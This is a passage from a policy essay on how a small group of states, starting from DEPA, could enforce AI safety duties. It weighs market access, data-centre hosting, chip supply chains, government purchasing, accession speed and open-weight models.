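The largest markets have the most influence over developers, and the EU market is far larger than that of DEPA's five members. Developers have withheld products even from the EU. Google's Bard chatbot launched there in July 2023, two months after it had opened in some 180 countries, and in 2024 Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Google launched Bard in the EU after changing how it handled privacy, which suggests that a large enough market can win concessions. A developer would lose much less by leaving DEPA's markets if its members made a similar demand alone.

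Losing access would also hurt the members. An opinion article from Forethought, a research organisation, treats secure access to American AI as what middle powers need most, for their economies and their armed forces. It advises them to bargain for it by supporting the United States and adopting its products widely. On this view, a government that carried out a threat to ban uncertified models would lose what it needs most. The threat is most believable when the condition is easy to meet, as with incident reports, and least believable when a developer would have to hold back a model.

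Companies may also comply in one market and not in others. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules spread less easily than the EU's privacy law did, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare safety documents only for countries that demand them. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so it is cheaper to adopt them worldwide. Selective compliance matters less for reporting and testing than for other duties. If Korea tests a model, the result also applies to the same model in Brazil, whatever the company files there.

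Hosting data centres gives some states a second source of influence. A country has full legal power over data centres on its territory, even those used by foreign companies. The United Arab Emirates, which has applied to join DEPA, agreed in 2025 to host a very large campus for American AI companies. A host could require security standards or ask companies to report large training runs. But companies choose sites partly for light regulation, so if a group of states made heavy demands, companies would probably build the next campus elsewhere. Security rules are an exception because they also protect the developer.

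In theory, chip-making equipment offers the strongest leverage. MIRI describes a narrow supply chain in which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips. Two of the three main suppliers of the fast memory they need, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean, so DEPA already has one member that the industry could hardly do without. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would restrict exports of advanced chips to states that did not meet an international agency's safeguards. Such an agreement would need Taiwan, so it would have to be open to separate customs territories, as the CPTPP is.

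The suppliers would find it very hard to use this power against the United States. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, American companies design most of the chips, and ASML's best machines use light sources made in California. A cutoff would also take effect slowly, because developers could keep using the chips they already had. Forethought's article suggests that middle powers could threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead, but says this is far outside what politicians will now consider. The threat would be used to secure access to AI, and governments that used their influence for access would have less left for safety. The supply chain is more useful for an agreement that the United States supports, as was the case with Montreal's trade ban.

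Governments are also large customers. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying AI requires suppliers to provide evidence about their systems. The guideline is not legally enforceable, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Several governments could adopt the same purchasing conditions without a treaty. A developer that refused them would lose contracts, even if no government banned its products.

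### Weak terms as a ceiling

Critics of soft agreements fear that the first text will set the upper limit on what anyone ever requires. A developer can tell a government that it already meets the international standard, and a ministry that has just finished one negotiation has little desire to start another. Trade agreements can even make stricter national rules unlawful. For example, the clauses on source code might prevent governments from requiring inspections.

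Drafters can guard against some of this. The agreement could state that its duties are a minimum and that nothing in it prevents a stricter law. It could also set a date on which the terms tighten unless the parties vote to stop them, so governments that want to do less would have to win a vote. Under DEPA's present rules, by contrast, one party's refusal keeps the text as it is. Members could also let a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits, as the Montreal Protocol does.

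The objection is strongest where a group starts with wording that requires nothing, hoping to improve it later. DEPA's AI article has not changed since 2020, while the data rules, which companies cared about, became enforceable in less than four years. Founders of a safety agreement would do better to begin with one firm duty they can accept than with five soft ones.

### Slow accession and fast models

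South Korea took about 31 months to join DEPA. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would double between eight and nine times during an accession as long as Korea's, growing nearly 400-fold. If the best models could manage 27-hour tasks when a country applied, then by the time it joined, the best models could manage tasks of more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

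These figures are illustrative, and the real pace may be slower, but even at half the speed the time horizon would grow about twentyfold while one country joined. A treaty that named particular dangerous abilities when Korea applied would have been out of date by the time Korea joined.

Much of the delay comes from DEPA's own rules, and the founders of a safety agreement could choose different ones. Any state can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty by depositing a document, and any WTO member can accept the e-commerce agreement in the same way. The safety agreement could let states take on its basic duties this way and decide separately who can see sensitive reports. That would prevent one member from delaying an applicant, without obliging anyone to share secrets with a rival. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it.

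These changes would shorten the wait for willing states, but they would do nothing about unwilling ones or the time a parliament needs to pass a law. Governments can legislate without waiting for a treaty, as California did, and Schwab and colleagues argue that countries could close many of the gaps they found by acting alone. If several passed similarly worded laws, a later agreement could link laws that already worked. The thresholds would still need a quicker procedure than amendment, such as updates by a technical body like the one in MIRI's draft.

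### Models that anyone can download

Some developers have published the weights of models close to the frontier. Scher and colleagues counted the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B among the near-frontier models of late 2025. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that open weights have already put the means of significant harm into circulation.

Open weights weaken most of what a small group could do. A member can stop a company from selling a model, but cannot stop people from copying weights that are already public. Bayer's proposal to control the interfaces through which programs use AI models has the same gap, because someone who runs a downloaded model needs no outside interface. Security rules for weights are pointless once the developer has published them. Open weights also limit what an agreement with the United States alone could achieve. If American developers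 paused, and a Chinese company caught up and published its weights, anyone could download a model as capable as the American ones.

Testing is the one obligation that becomes easier, because official testers need nobody's permission to examine a model they can download. A group without the United States or China could therefore study the leading open models as thoroughly as it liked. If it found a dangerous ability, it could warn its members within weeks and require cloud companies on their territory to stop offering the model, but it could not withdraw the copies that people had already made.
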